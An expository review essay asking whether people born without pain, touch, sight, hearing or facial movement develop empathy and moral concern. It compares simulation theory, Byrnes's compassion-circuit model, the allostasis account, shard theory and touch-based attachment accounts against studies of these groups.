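# Moral and social development in people born without pain, touch, sight, hearing or facial movement

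## What is being asked, and what a condition present from birth can show

In moral and social development, children become attached to the people who raise them, come to understand what others feel and think, and acquire a sense of how people ought to treat one another. Many accounts give the body a large part in this. On these accounts, children understand what a fall means for somebody else by remembering the pain of their own falls, and a parent's touch and smile are what first make company pleasant. But some people have never felt pain, seen a face, or been able to smile back. Do they come to care about others as other children do?

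Bedny and Saxe (2012) point out in *Insights into the origins of knowledge from the cognitive neuroscience of blindness* that nearly all children share most of their genes and much of their experience, including sounds, sights, language and the company of other people. Researchers therefore struggle to separate what genes and experience each contribute by studying ordinary children. Studying people who lack one kind of experience can show whether development depends on it. A blind infant sees no faces, cannot follow anyone's gaze and has little means of knowing that two people nearby are hugging. If blind children still develop an ordinary understanding of other people, then seeing those things is not necessary for it.

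Six groups of people allow comparisons of this kind:

- People with congenital insensitivity to pain have never felt pain, though most of them feel touch.
- A very small number of people have grown up without touch, and some of them also lack the sense of where their limbs are.
- People with Möbius syndrome cannot smile or frown, because the nerves that move the face did not develop properly before birth.
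- People blind from birth have never seen an expression, a gesture or a glance.
- Deaf children miss the human voice and, unless someone signs with them, much of the conversation around them; a few children are both deaf and blind.
- People born without limbs, or paralysed from the start of life, have never made many of the movements they watch others make.

### Innate reward and its channels

An innate reward is a signal, fixed by the genes, that marks some events as good or bad and so guides what the brain learns. Pain is a negative example and sweetness a positive one. An essay in the magazine Asterisk gives food and warmth as the obvious cases and adds play, exploration and social bonding. Even a crude signal can matter a good deal, because a baby who likes a caregiver's touch will seek the caregiver out and then learn many things in that company that no gene specifies. Steven Byrnes,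 an AI safety researcher, argues in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) that compassion, friendship and the sense of justice all arise from innate drives.

A channel is one route by which the body or senses deliver such signals, or information about other people. Byrnes lists the sight of another human, a voice, a touch and a smell among the things an animal's brain can respond to without having learned to.

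The six conditions take away different kinds of things. Insensitivity to pain removes a reward signal but leaves the child able to see and hear other people. Deafness mostly removes information. That loss could be serious if children build the concept of belief from conversation, as in the "constructivist" account described in *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*. Blindness hides other people's faces and movements and also deprives the child of any first-hand experience of seeing, as *Autistic-Like Features in Visually Impaired Children* describes. If Byrnes is right that the brainstem reacts to faces by itself, blindness also removes a source of innate reward.

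### Four things that go by the name of empathy

Suppose a boy sees his sister shut her hand in a door. He may wince and feel upset himself, which is emotional sharing. He may want her hand to stop hurting, for her sake, and run for help, which is concern. He may work out that she is more angry than hurt because he left the door swinging, which is perspective-taking. And he may think that he did wrong, or that he ought to help even someone he dislikes, which is moral judgement.

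*The Benefits and Costs of Empathy in Moral Decision Making* (Decety, 2025) treats sharing, concern and perspective-taking as interacting parts of empathy that depend on partly separate brain systems. It distinguishes empathy from morality, which it describes as a set of values, norms and practices that restrain selfishness and make cooperation easier.

In daily life the parts of empathy usually occur together, which is probably why we use one word for all of them. When people reported their own moments of empathy for *The Experience of Empathy in Everyday Life*, they named all three parts 75% of the time and only one part 5% of the time. But a person can have difficulty with one part and not the others. *Moral foundations in autistic people and people with systemizing minds* summarises research showing that autistic people on average find it harder to infer what others think or feel, while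 their emotional response to others is intact or even heightened and their concern is often undiminished. Sharing another person's distress can also work against concern, because someone overwhelmed by it may leave the room. Decety describes a brain-imaging experiment in which participants listened to true stories of illness and homelessness and rated their feelings from moment to moment. Concern was associated with activity in the striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, areas involved in reward and value, and distress with activity in the insula and the somatosensory cortex, which handles bodily sensation.

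Concern for others and moral judgement can also conflict. In an experiment by Kogut and Ritov that Decety recounts, participants offered about as much money for a drug to save one child as for a drug to save eight. When they saw the single child's name, age and picture, their donations to that child rose sharply, and the empathy they reported accounted for the rise. Few people would defend this pattern of giving as a moral principle. Concern and judgement are still linked. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* reports that people with less concern for others more often gave utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas, choosing the best total outcome even at someone's expense. Personal distress did not predict these answers in any of its three experiments. Measuring a person's concern therefore gives some information about their moral judgements, but it is a poor substitute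 for measuring those judgements directly.

Research on the six groups covers these four things very unevenly. Studies of pain insensitivity have mostly looked at emotional sharing. *Walking a fine line* summarises work in which Danziger and colleagues gave people who had never felt pain a questionnaire on emotional empathy and scanned them as they watched others in pain. The insula and the cingulate cortex responded much as they do in people who feel pain. It is less clear whether this response amounts to emotional sharing. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* raises the possibility that people with the condition reach the response by reasoning about the other person, and notes proposals that these regions react to anything that stands out as important. *Pain suffering and the self* reports that the insula also responds when people born without a limb see that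 limb hurt in somebody else, and that inference may drive the response.

Studies of blind and deaf children usually examine theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and feelings to others, and usually measure it with the false-belief task. *Pragmatic Abilities in Children with Congenital Visual Impairment* describes a version in which a doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes away, and another doll moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look. Most children begin to answer correctly between the ages of three and five. Studies of Möbius syndrome mostly test whether participants can name the emotion on a face. This is at best a first step in perspective-taking, and a person can recognise someone's fear without caring about it.

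Few studies in any of the six groups test moral values directly. Empathy questionnaires come closer to measuring concern for others than tests of naming the emotions in faces do, but they rely on people's descriptions of themselves, which may be biased because most people would like to be kind.

### What a single person can refute

The claim that a channel is necessary for concern means that nobody develops concern without it. One well-documented person who has never had the channel but has ordinary concern is enough to refute that claim, even if such people are rare and others with the same condition fare badly.

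*Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* (Vannuscorps, Andres and Caramazza, 2020) uses this argument against a strong form of simulation theory, the view that we understand others' feelings or actions by partly reproducing them in our own brain and body. If reading a face requires covertly imitating it, then no one with a face paralysed from birth should read faces as well as other people do. The researchers tested 11 people with Möbius syndrome. To count as normal, participants had to score no more than 0.85 standard deviations below the comparison group's average on each of five difficult tests of expression recognition. They also had to do no worse on those tests than on recognising identities and emotional voices, and to make the same kinds of mistake as everyone else. Two of the 11 met all these criteria, which the researchers call an "existence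 proof".

This kind of existence proof holds only if the absence is total. The two successful participants could still move the corners of the mouth a little, and the upper eyelids. Vannuscorps and colleagues checked whether this could have helped them. The movements were much the same whichever expression the two attempted, and viewers shown the recordings could not tell the expressions apart. These results largely address the concern, though a defender of simulation could still say that the brain might plan a smile that the muscles never carry out. Incomplete absence is a larger problem with other conditions. For example, Bedny and Saxe note that deafness reduces a child's access to language but does not remove it entirely.

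The absence also has to date from birth. A man who loses all feeling below the chest at thirty has had thirty years to learn what pain is, and he may have developed his concern for others during that time. A low score for concern would be just as hard to interpret. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* reports that injured participants scored lower than healthy ones on questionnaire scales of concern and perspective-taking. It attributes part of the difference to chronic pain, which has nothing to do with how they learned to care as children.

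"Congenital" does not always mean present from birth. *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies the word to any loss of sight up to the age of three. A child who lost their sight at two would already have seen many faces, and this early experience may matter more than its length suggests. Bedny and Saxe cite findings that people who go without vision for a few months in infancy still have trouble perceiving faces as adults.

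An exception applies only to the ability that was tested. Vannuscorps and colleagues showed that two people could recognise facial expressions without being able to make them, but they did not test concern for others, so their result does not show whether it can develop without facial movement.

A channel that is unnecessary for a task can still contribute to it in people who have that channel. Vannuscorps and colleagues note that watching a speaker's lips changes what listeners hear, although hearing speech does not require sight. They accept that their own result does not rule out a role for simulation in typical people, though they think the burden of proof now lies with those who believe in one. Sessa, Schiano Lomoriello and colleagues looked for evidence of such a role in *Degenerate pathway for processing smile and other emotional expressions* (2022). They recorded brain activity in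 seven people with Möbius syndrome and seven without while both groups compared subtly different faces and animal shapes. The groups were similarly accurate. In the comparison group, the response to faces involved areas including the premotor cortex, which helps to plan movement. In the Möbius group, it came several tens of milliseconds later and involved areas further down in the temporal lobe. The researchers conclude that a different pathway had taken over, an arrangement that biologists call degeneracy. The groups were very small, and activity in a motor area does not prove that the area helps with recognition. But even without this experiment, a person who recognises expressions without being able to make them shows only that another way of recognising them exists.

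This matters most when several channels are missing at once. A child may be able to learn concern through either pain or touch. If so, people missing only one would still learn it, but someone missing both might not. An AI system without a body is in roughly that last position, since it has no pain, no caregiver's touch and no hunger. Byrnes wants to know how humans come to care about one another because someone may one day build an AI that learns as the brain does, and its builders would want it to care about people. Developers train today's language models quite differently, as the Asterisk essay notes, so it is uncertain how much of what we learn about humans applies to them. Six findings that people can do without one channel would not show that anyone can do without all of them.

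### Late development and lasting difference

When a group does score lower, the age of testing may be the whole explanation. Yang and colleagues gave false-belief tasks to sighted and visually impaired children. The sighted children reached full marks by the age of eight, and the blind and partially sighted children by eleven. A study that stopped at nine would have found a deficit, and a study that started at twelve would have found nothing. (Each age group consisted of different children, so these are snapshots and nobody followed a child as the gap closed.)

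The size of a delay also depends on the test. According to Yang and colleagues, earlier studies had put blind children four to seven years behind sighted children. Brambring and Asbrock, in *Validity of False Belief Tasks in Blind Children*, suspected that the tasks relied on visual experience and replaced them with tasks based on touch and sound. The 45 blind children in their study reached the pass mark at 80 months and the 37 sighted children at 61 months, a gap of just over a year and a half.

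A delay that children later make up is compatible with the channel being unnecessary, though it suggests that the channel normally helps. A difference that lasts into adulthood would matter more. False-belief tasks are not well suited to finding one, because once everyone gets full marks, the scores no longer distinguish a child who follows a conversation easily from one who has to work at it.

### What else comes with the condition

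A lasting difference might still have nothing to do with the missing channel, because whatever damaged the eyes may have damaged the brain too. Begeer, Dik and colleagues (2014), in *A New Look at Theory of Mind in Children*, compared 22 children whose blindness had neural causes, nine whose blindness lay in the eyes alone, and 103 sighted children. Only the children with neural causes were behind in theory of mind. Nine children are too few to rule out a modest delay in the group with eye damage alone, but the result makes it hard to draw conclusions from older studies that mixed the two kinds of blindness.

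Möbius syndrome raises the same difficulty. *Autonomic Responses to Emotional Stimuli in Children Affected by Facial Palsy* reports that it can occur with other conditions, including hearing loss, limb anomalies, mild intellectual disability (about 9 to 15% of patients) and autistic-like behaviour (up to 5%). Of the nine participants who did not meet Vannuscorps and colleagues' standard, seven did as badly or worse at recognising identities or emotional voices, tasks that should not depend on being able to move one's face.

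Other people's reactions are also part of the child's upbringing. According to *Testing EEG functional connectivity between sensorimotor and face processing visual regions*, people with Möbius syndrome have social difficulties mostly because others cannot read their faces. A stranger may take a still face for coldness, and parents of a baby who never smiles have to learn other signs of pleasure. Parents of a child who feels no pain have to prevent injuries that pain would normally help the child avoid, and may become stricter or more anxious as a result. Operations and fractures can keep a child in hospital for long periods, away from family and other children. Any of these experiences could affect attachment or empathy even in a child with all their senses intact.

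Nearly all of these problems lower scores, so a low group average is weak evidence that the missing channel matters. An ordinary score despite them is fairly strong evidence that a person can do without it. The main bias in the other direction is that research volunteers may be the people who have done well. Families and teachers may also put into words what other children learn by watching. Among 166 visually impaired young people aged 7 to 19, Yang and colleagues found that verbal ability predicted theory of mind, while the amount of remaining sight did not.

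## How bodily signals could give rise to concern for others

Theorists disagree about how pain and sight contribute to concern for others, so they also disagree about whether lacking either should impair a child's concern. Some think we feel for an injured friend because seeing the injury evokes our own experience of being hurt. Others give pain no special role and attribute concern to an inherited response to other people, or to the experience of being fed and comforted by our parents. Concern for others in a child who has never felt pain would therefore be a serious problem mainly for theories that treat the experience of injury as indispensable.

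### Simulation and shared representations

Simulation theory implies that we understand a burn on someone else's hand by running a faint version of our own response to burns. Decety and Moriguchi (2007), in *The empathic brain and its dysfunction in psychiatric populations*, build this idea into a larger model of empathy. They propose that seeing another person act or feel something automatically activates the observer's own brain representation of that action or feeling, and that some of the feeling carries over because the brain uses the same representation for both people. They think empathy also requires the observer to know whose feeling it is, take the other person's point of view and keep the feeling under control. An observer who loses track of whose feeling it is has only caught an emotion, as when one crying baby sets off another.

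The best-known evidence concerns pain. In a typical experiment, a volunteer in a brain scanner sometimes receives a painful shock and sometimes sees a signal that another person is receiving one. The anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex become more active in both cases. According to the shared-representation account, these regions help make pain unpleasant, and the observer also uses them to understand how unpleasant the shock is for the other person. Regions that register the location of pain respond less reliably to other people's pain, which would explain why we can wince at a friend's burned hand without feeling pain in our own.

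This overlap calls for caution because a scanner averages over a very large number of neurons, so two separate groups of cells in the same small area can look like one. These regions may also not be specific to pain. Decety and Moriguchi themselves cite findings that the two are active together during all human emotions, so a response to a stranger's burn could be alarm or disgust.

A chimpanzee experiment by Parr is also ambiguous. The animals' skin temperature fell, a sign of negative arousal, when they watched videos of other chimpanzees receiving injections, but not when they watched a chimpanzee chasing the vet. It also fell when the videos showed only needles. Chimpanzees that had learned to fear needles from their own injections would react this way without sharing anybody's feelings.

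Simulation theory also has a motor version, concerning the face. People copy one another's accents, postures, speed of talking and moods without noticing. According to the facial feedback hypothesis, this copying helps us share feelings. When you smile, my face smiles slightly in return, and the sensation of smiling makes me a little happier, which helps me tell how you feel. Experiments on whether posing a smile improves people's mood have had mixed results, and the effects tend to be small.

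There are two problems with the evidence that mimicry produces concern. Decety and Moriguchi describe a study in which participants who had been imitated by an experimenter were afterwards more helpful and generous, even towards people who had taken no part in the imitation. This suggests that being copied makes people kinder, but the hypothesis requires that the person doing the copying comes to understand or care more. Decety and Moriguchi also note that autistic people mimic well when asked to but not spontaneously, and suggest that this may be the origin of their difficulties in connecting emotionally with others. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with the more recent research, described earlier, in which autistic people's emotional response to others was intact or even heightened.

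### An inherited circuit for compassion

Steven Byrnes asks how innate drives can respond to what a person has learned. He divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala and acquires its content during life, and a Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, where genes specify drives such as the aversion to pain. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2022), he imagines an acquaintance, Rita, making a remark about politics that implies he is stupid. The remark stings, and he thinks an innate drive is responsible. But his knowledge of Rita and of politics consists of patterns among neurons that genes could not have labelled in advance, so it is unclear how the insult triggers the drive. It is equally unclear how knowing that a friend is in pain could trigger one.

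Byrnes's first answer was that the brain's concepts overlap. Over a lifetime, part of the brain learns to trigger a cringe when somebody punches you in the stomach. Thinking about another man being punched there involves some of the same neural activity, so it should trigger a weaker cringe. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. It is involuntary and lasts a fraction of a second. It need not lead to kindness, since envy and gloating also require some sense of how the other person feels.

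If I am never hurt when someone else is punched, my brain should learn to treat the punch as harmless to me, and my cringe at seeing it should fade. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes points out that brains easily attach different feelings to similar things, as they do in anyone who likes feta and dislikes tofu. He is replying to Beren Millidge, who has argued that empathy needs no special evolved ability and follows naturally from the way brains learn about reward.

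The model in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* therefore includes a way to prevent the correction. Suppose Nadia hears a cry from the kitchen and finds her friend Tom clutching a burnt hand.

1. Circuits in Nadia's brainstem react to simple patterns that usually mean a human being is there, such as a face, a voice, a touch, a gait or eyes looking at her. Any of these turns on the same signal in the Steering Subsystem, the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. (A conspecific is a member of the same species.) Learned associations can turn it on as well, so it would also come on if Tom rang her from the hospital.
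2. Nadia's attention goes to Tom. For a fraction of a second it also leaves the sensations of her own body. The parts of her cortex that normally represent how she feels can then settle on whatever feeling best fits what she is seeing, which is Tom's.
3. Another part of her brain has spent years learning to predict her own pleasure and displeasure from her own bodily feelings. It now receives a representation of Tom's feeling and predicts displeasure. Because this predictor learns only while Nadia is attending to her own body, it never gets the correction that she is in fact unhurt.
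4. The Steering Subsystem now has two signals, the flag and the prediction of displeasure. Together they amount to the information that somebody else is suffering.
5. A further setting, which Byrnes calls the friend (+) vs enemy (–) parameter, determines what happens next. Tom is a friend, so his displeasure is unpleasant for Nadia. If she hated him, the sign would flip and she would enjoy it. Her own bodily arousal scales the response, so that she reacts more strongly to people who matter a great deal in her life.

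When Nadia runs the cold tap, Tom's face relaxes and her own discomfort eases. Her brain reinforces the thoughts that came just before the relief. In this model, after enough such episodes, she wants to help Tom for its own sake. That desire is concern in the sense used here, even though she learned it from a signal about her own comfort.

Byrnes leaves open how the brain classifies someone as a friend. People might come to seem more like friends partly because good things happen in their company, for instance when they bring food to someone who is hungry. If so, ordinary bodily care in the model would also help determine whom a child tends to feel compassion for.

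The model depends little on any single sense. A voice can set the flag if a face cannot. The predictor in the third step has to learn from the person's own feelings, but the circuit responds to pleasure and displeasure in general, and somebody who has never felt pain has still been cold, sick, hungry and lonely. Byrnes does not discuss people who lack a sense, but the model seems to imply that they should develop compassion. They might apply it unevenly, though. If Nadia had never felt a burn, she might see Tom's hand and think nothing much was wrong.

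#### Sympathy, approval and looking away

*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025), a follow-up published in November 2025, lists that kind of error as one of five ways compassion can fail. An observer may wrongly believe that the other person is fine, not be paying attention, fail to see the other as a person, regard them as an enemy, or think them unimportant.

In the follow-up, the circuit's output also depends on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether they are thinking about the observer. With a friend, the circuit produces what Byrnes calls Sympathy Reward, which makes the friend's happiness pleasant and their suffering unpleasant. If the friend is also thinking about the observer, it produces Approval Reward, the pleasure of being liked or admired. With enemies, it produces pleasure in their suffering and a wish to provoke them.

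The same circuit produces both sympathy and approval rewards because eye contact strongly triggers it, and someone who makes eye contact with you is nearly always thinking about you. If Tom looks up gratefully while Nadia is holding his hand under the tap, her brain registers his pleasure while it is directed at her. After enough such moments, she comes to want people to be pleased with her in particular. Byrnes thinks this wish explains much of why people seek credit, avoid blame and follow norms, and that general moral principles seem right to us largely because of the two rewards together.

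Byrnes accepts that, under Sympathy Reward, Nadia can end her own discomfort by leaving the kitchen as well as by helping Tom. He gives several possible reasons why people do not always look away. They may like to think of themselves as compassionate people whom others would admire, anxiety may hold their attention on the problem, and other social drives such as love may make them stay.

According to *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, the balance between compassion and the wish for approval depends on which events set off the circuit most often. A missing sense could shift that balance. A sighted child may notice a stranger crying on the far side of a playground, while a blind child notices other people mostly when they are close enough to hear or touch, and often because they are speaking to the child. Extrapolating from Byrnes's reasoning, we might expect approval to be a relatively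 stronger motive for the blind child. A noisy household would weaken this effect, since a blind child there would overhear many quarrels and much crying that had nothing to do with them.

#### How sure Byrnes is

Byrnes is less confident about the more specific parts of his model. He describes the division of the brain, the innate detectors and the learned predictors as "rock-solid", and feels "pretty good" about the control of attention and the reading of other people's feelings. He regards the compassion circuit as much more speculative and "oversimplified at best". His May 2026 preprint version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* has the same main ingredients, according to its abstract: visual detectors in the brainstem, supervised learning in the amygdala, and signals from the brainstem that control attention and the rate of learning.

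Nobody has found the neurons for the flag or for the friend-or-enemy parameter. Byrnes guesses that both are in the hypothalamus and suggests looking for the flag by tracing where the brain's innate face detector sends its signals. Rats will free a trapped companion only if they are friendly towards it, which is suggestive. But Byrnes acknowledges that a simpler mechanism might be enough, since rats may find a companion's happy squeak rewarding in itself. If human compassion grew out of a similar built-in liking for happy voices, deaf children would lose its source, whereas they would lose only one of its triggers if any sign of a person can set the flag.

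### Learning to value people from their care

Some neuroscientists doubt that babies inherit any specifically social drives. They suggest that babies become attached to other people because they are born helpless. This view may be called the allostasis account, after the body's continual adjustment of its internal state, such as its temperature and blood sugar, in anticipation of its needs. A newborn cannot manage this alone, so an adult has to supply milk, warmth and calm, and the baby finds the resulting relief rewarding.

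The rest is learning by association. Every feed brings a rise in blood sugar together with a particular face, voice, smell and touch. The baby's brain gradually combines these into a concept of the caregiver as the thing that makes the body feel better. A simple equation describes how a prediction changes with experience:

new prediction = old prediction + τ × (what happened − old prediction)

Here τ is the weight the brain gives to surprises. Suppose, using invented numbers, a baby hears her father's voice and expects relief of 2 on a scale of 10, but the relief is 8. If τ is 0.5, the new prediction is 2 + 0.5 × 6, or 5. After another feed that brings the same relief, it is 6.5. The voice alone now raises the expectation of comfort, and the baby has a reason to want him near. If he responds only now and then, the prediction keeps rising and falling, and the baby learns less from hearing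 him.

A second equation describes how the baby recognises a caregiver, by combining evidence from inside the body with evidence from the senses:

P(caregiver | body, senses) ∝ P(caregiver) × P(body | caregiver) × P(senses | caregiver)

The probability that the caregiver is present is proportional to how likely that was beforehand, multiplied by how well the baby's bodily feelings and the sights, sounds and smells fit with the caregiver's presence. A blind baby cannot see the caregiver's face, but the voice, smell and touch may be enough to identify one person among a few. On this account, however, the baby does need reliable care. Proponents therefore expect social development to suffer after premature birth, during a parent's depression or in orphanages, because the link between a particular person and bodily relief is weak or irregular in these situations.

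Proponents of this view draw much of their evidence from the brain. In adults, two large networks that are active in social tasks overlap heavily with the systems that regulate the body. Newborns do not yet have these networks in their adult form, and the main parts of one begin to work together only at about six months. This late development does not show that the networks are learned, since puberty also comes years after birth and is not learned. The proponents accept that a circuit can be innate and still emerge only with experience. The overlap is also compatible with Byrnes's model, in which social drives depend on bodily feelings as well.

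Experiments on rats are better evidence that care has lasting effects. Some rat mothers look after their pups much more attentively than others, and their daughters usually grow up to treat their own pups the same way. When researchers gave daughters of inattentive mothers to attentive foster mothers, the daughters became attentive mothers, so genes cannot be the whole explanation. In one long study of people, those who had received sensitive care as children managed their emotions better with their romantic partners 37 years later. But the researchers could not swap families as in the rat experiments, so the genes that parents and children share could also explain this result.

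The two accounts lead to different predictions about a hypothetical baby who is fed and kept warm by machines while a friendly adult sits beside the cot and talks. If Byrnes is right about innate detectors, the baby should still come to care about the adult's face and voice. On the allostasis account, the baby should be much less interested in the adult, who has done little to meet its bodily needs.

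Valuing people is also different from caring about them. A baby who learns that his father brings warmth has learned to want his father, much as he might want a blanket. Wanting his father to be happy is a further step. Proponents say that children gradually become experts in other people's bodily needs as well as their own, and that infants start to influence others' states within months. That explains how a child could find out what his father needs, but it is less clear why he would care whether his father gets it.

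### Values from a few crude rewards

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022 as a general account of human values. They think that genes supply only fairly crude rewards, and that people develop values from these rewards through experience. Their first example is a baby who likes the sweetness of juice. When she gets juice, she becomes more likely to repeat what she was just doing and thinking in similar situations, so she learns to reach for the pouch, then to crawl to where it might be. They call the resulting influence on her decisions a "shard", and it becomes active when juice seems obtainable.

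*The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, gives a social example. You tell a joke, your friend smiles, and the smile is rewarding. Your brain strengthens the thoughts that led you to tell the joke and to meet your friend. This forms a friendship shard, which inclines you to spend time with your friend the next time they are around.

The example doesn't explain why the smile was rewarding to begin with. If genes make smiles rewarding, then not all the rewards are as crude as sweetness, and the theory is closer to Byrnes's. If the smile became rewarding because smiling people had earlier brought milk and juice, the theory is closer to the allostasis account. Shard theory on its own is compatible with either explanation, which makes it hard to test on people who have never seen a smile.

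Pope said in an interview with AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research, that shard theory could not rule out evil values because some humans have them. As supporting evidence for the theory, he discussed a neural network that researchers had trained to reach a piece of cheese in the top right-hand corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the network still headed for the corner. Turner's group found that it had acquired two separate tendencies, to go to the top right and to go to any cheese nearby. This illustrates a shard, but the evidence concerns only a maze-solving program. Critics have also noted that a dog raised in a human family does not end up with human values, so shared experience cannot fully explain how people acquire them.

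Shard theory and Byrnes's model disagree about whether a value can outlive the reward that formed it. Pope told AXRP that rewards shape how people think without making them pursue reward. On this view, a child who came to love her grandmother partly because of the sweets might still love her after the sweets ran out. According to *Social drives 1*, the brain soon unlearns desires that stop predicting reward. Byrnes would say that the child's love persists because her grandmother's happiness is itself rewarding. People who lose a channel late in life lose an old reward and may keep their values, but both theories could explain this because these people usually still have many other rewards.

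### Touch as the foundation of attachment

Attachment researchers have often singled out touch as essential. The classic evidence comes from the 1950s, when the psychologist Harry Harlow separated infant rhesus monkeys from their mothers and gave them two artificial ones, one made of bare wire and the other covered in soft cloth. Even infants that got all their milk from the wire figure spent most of their time clinging to the cloth one. They were attached to it because something about the contact was rewarding in itself, not because it provided food.

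Harlow's experiment falls well short of showing that an infant without touch cannot form attachments, because all his monkeys had a sense of touch and the experiment compared two things to hold. Infants that had soft cloth to cling to but grew up without other monkeys still behaved very abnormally as adults, so soft contact was not enough for normal development. Those that could play with other young monkeys every day did far better. This does not show that company can replace touch, because young monkeys play by wrestling, which also involves touch.

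In human families, it is also hard to separate the effects of touch from those of other kinds of care. A premature baby lying on a parent's bare chest also gets warmth, a heartbeat, a smell and a voice. Children in neglectful orphanages lack not only cuddles but also conversation, play and anyone who knows them well. Studying a person born without touch but raised by devoted parents would separate these effects much better than any study of neglect.

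Touch might plausibly have a special role. Human skin has slow nerve fibres that respond best to gentle stroking, and in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* Byrnes groups their signals, along with pain and temperature, with interoception, the sensing of the body's own state. In his model, a caress would therefore both signal to the brainstem that a person is there and feel good. Sight and hearing can replace the information more easily than they can replace the pleasure, but a caregiver also provides many pleasures other than touch.

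### Predictions for the six groups

The table compares what the accounts imply should happen when a channel is missing from birth. Proponents have made very few of these predictions themselves. A dagger (†) marks an inference from the account.

The simulation column uses the strong form of the theory that Vannuscorps and colleagues tested, which more moderate simulation theorists would not accept. Most of the other entries predict fairly normal development, because in Byrnes's model, the allostasis account and shard theory, one source of reward or information can replace another. Ordinary concern in a person without pain or touch would therefore count heavily against strong simulation or the claim that touch is essential, but would do little to decide among the other accounts. A lasting lack of concern after the loss of a single channel, in someone with good care and no brain damage, would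 be harder to reconcile with those three accounts.

| Missing from birth | Strong simulation | Byrnes's model | Allostasis account | Shard theory | Touch as essential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | Little sharing of other people's pain† | Compassion develops, but the person may underestimate injuries† | Ordinary attachment, through relief of hunger and cold† | Ordinary concern if company is rewarding in other ways† | Ordinary attachment if touch is intact† |
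| Touch | Little sharing of what others feel on their skin† | Compassion develops through sight and hearing, with fewer pleasures to learn from† | Attachment develops through feeding and other care, perhaps more slowly† | Depends on the other rewards that people provide† | Attachment fails or is severely impaired |
| Sight | Little sharing through faces; voices may still work† | Compassion develops through voice and touch; approval may weigh more† | Attachment develops through voice, smell and touch† | Similar concern, learned in different situations† | Ordinary attachment† |
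| Hearing | Little sharing through voices; faces may still work† | Compassion develops through sight and touch† | Ordinary attachment; abstract social ideas come late without a shared language† | Similar concern, learned in different situations† | Ordinary attachment† |
| Facial movement | Poor recognition of other people's expressions | Ordinary compassion; the person may receive less approval from others† | Ordinary attachment unless caregivers misread the baby's needs† | Weaker social habits if people respond less warmly† | Ordinary attachment† |
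| Limb movement | Poor understanding of actions the person has never made† | Ordinary compassion† | Ordinary attachment, with a longer period of dependence† | Ordinary concern, with fewer habits of physical help† | Ordinary attachment if touch is intact† |

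## Congenital insensitivity to pain: judging pain one has never felt

People with congenital insensitivity to pain have never felt pain from a cut, a burn, a broken bone or an infection. The condition is inherited. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview* (Schon, Parker and Woods, 2018) reports fewer than 30 known cases in the United Kingdom, which suggests that the condition affects about one person in a million.

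Congenital insensitivity to pain results from mutations that affect nociceptors, the nerve cells that detect tissue damage and send signals towards the brain. Some mutations, such as those in the genes NGF and NTRK1, stop these cells from developing. The two genes produce a growth factor and its receptor, which young nociceptors need to survive. Other mutations allow the cells to develop but prevent them from sending signals. The gene SCN9A, for example, produces Nav1.7, a channel that helps start an electrical impulse by letting sodium into the nerve cell. People with no working copy of this gene feel no pain, even from a hammer blow to the thumb.

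People born without pain usually have normal touch, movement, reflexes and sense of where their limbs are. But the genetic forms differ in ways that matter for research on empathy. People with SCN9A mutations typically have normal intelligence but often cannot smell, so as babies many could not recognise a parent by scent. Most people with NTRK1 mutations have some intellectual disability, and some have behavioural problems. If they do badly on a test of understanding others, the result might be unrelated to the absence of pain. Even mutations in the same gene can have different effects. *Pathophysiology of Nociception and Rare Genetic Disorders with Increased Pain Threshold* describes one family with NGF mutations whose five affected children had mild intellectual disability, and another whose affected members had normal cognitive abilities.

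Some forms may also reduce the pleasure of touch, because the slow fibres that respond to stroking are similar to those that carry pain. *Tactile C fibers and their contributions to pleasant sensations* summarises a study by Morrison and colleagues of ten carriers of an NGF mutation, who had fewer thin nerve fibres than usual and found slow, gentle stroking less pleasant than comparison participants did. The original study, *Reduced C-afferent fibre density affects perceived pleasantness and empathy for touch*, also links the loss of fibres to the carriers' empathy for touch. A child with a severe mutation of this kind might therefore feel no pain and also get less pleasure from a cuddle.

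Growing up without pain is dangerous. Small children bite their tongues and fingers, burn themselves and sometimes pull out their own teeth. Dentists may file down the sharp edges of their teeth or fit a mouth guard. The children do not blink when something touches their eyes, so scratches can leave permanent scars. Fractures heal badly and joints can be destroyed because pain does not make the child rest. Children who cannot sweat, as is usual with NTRK1 mutations, can die of overheating. Doctors have to consider abuse when a child has many unexplained injuries, so some parents probably come under suspicion while doing their best to keep the child safe.

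Faulty nociceptors do not prevent these children from feeling fear, loneliness, nausea or grief. According to Schon and colleagues, the children probably still cry emotional tears, although injuries do not make them cry. Researchers have asked how well people who have never felt physical pain can judge it in others.

### Descriptions, faces and falls

Danziger, Prkachin and Willer studied this question in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006). They tested 12 adolescent and adult patients and a large comparison group. According to The Neurocritic's blog post about the study, *Misery and Empathy* (2006), the team confirmed that the patients felt no pain by pricking, pinching and pressing the skin of the face and all four limbs, and by applying temperatures of 0 and 50°C. None of the patients grimaced, pulled away or showed any discomfort.

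Participants then rated other people's pain in three ways. They read short descriptions, such as having a tooth drilled without a painkiller or being bitten by a mosquito, and scored each from 1 to 10. They looked at faces and judged whether the person was in pain. They also watched clips from a website of amateur accident videos, in which a gymnast fell from a bar, a boxer badly strained an ankle and a woman fell forward on a treadmill. Participants could not see the injured person's face or hear anyone cry out. They also completed the Balanced Emotional Empathy Scale, a questionnaire about how strongly they tend to feel what others feel.

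The patients rated the written descriptions much as everyone else did. They were about as likely to see pain in a face, and their average score on the empathy questionnaire was no different. But their ratings of the accident videos were lower and more variable, and the videos distressed them less.

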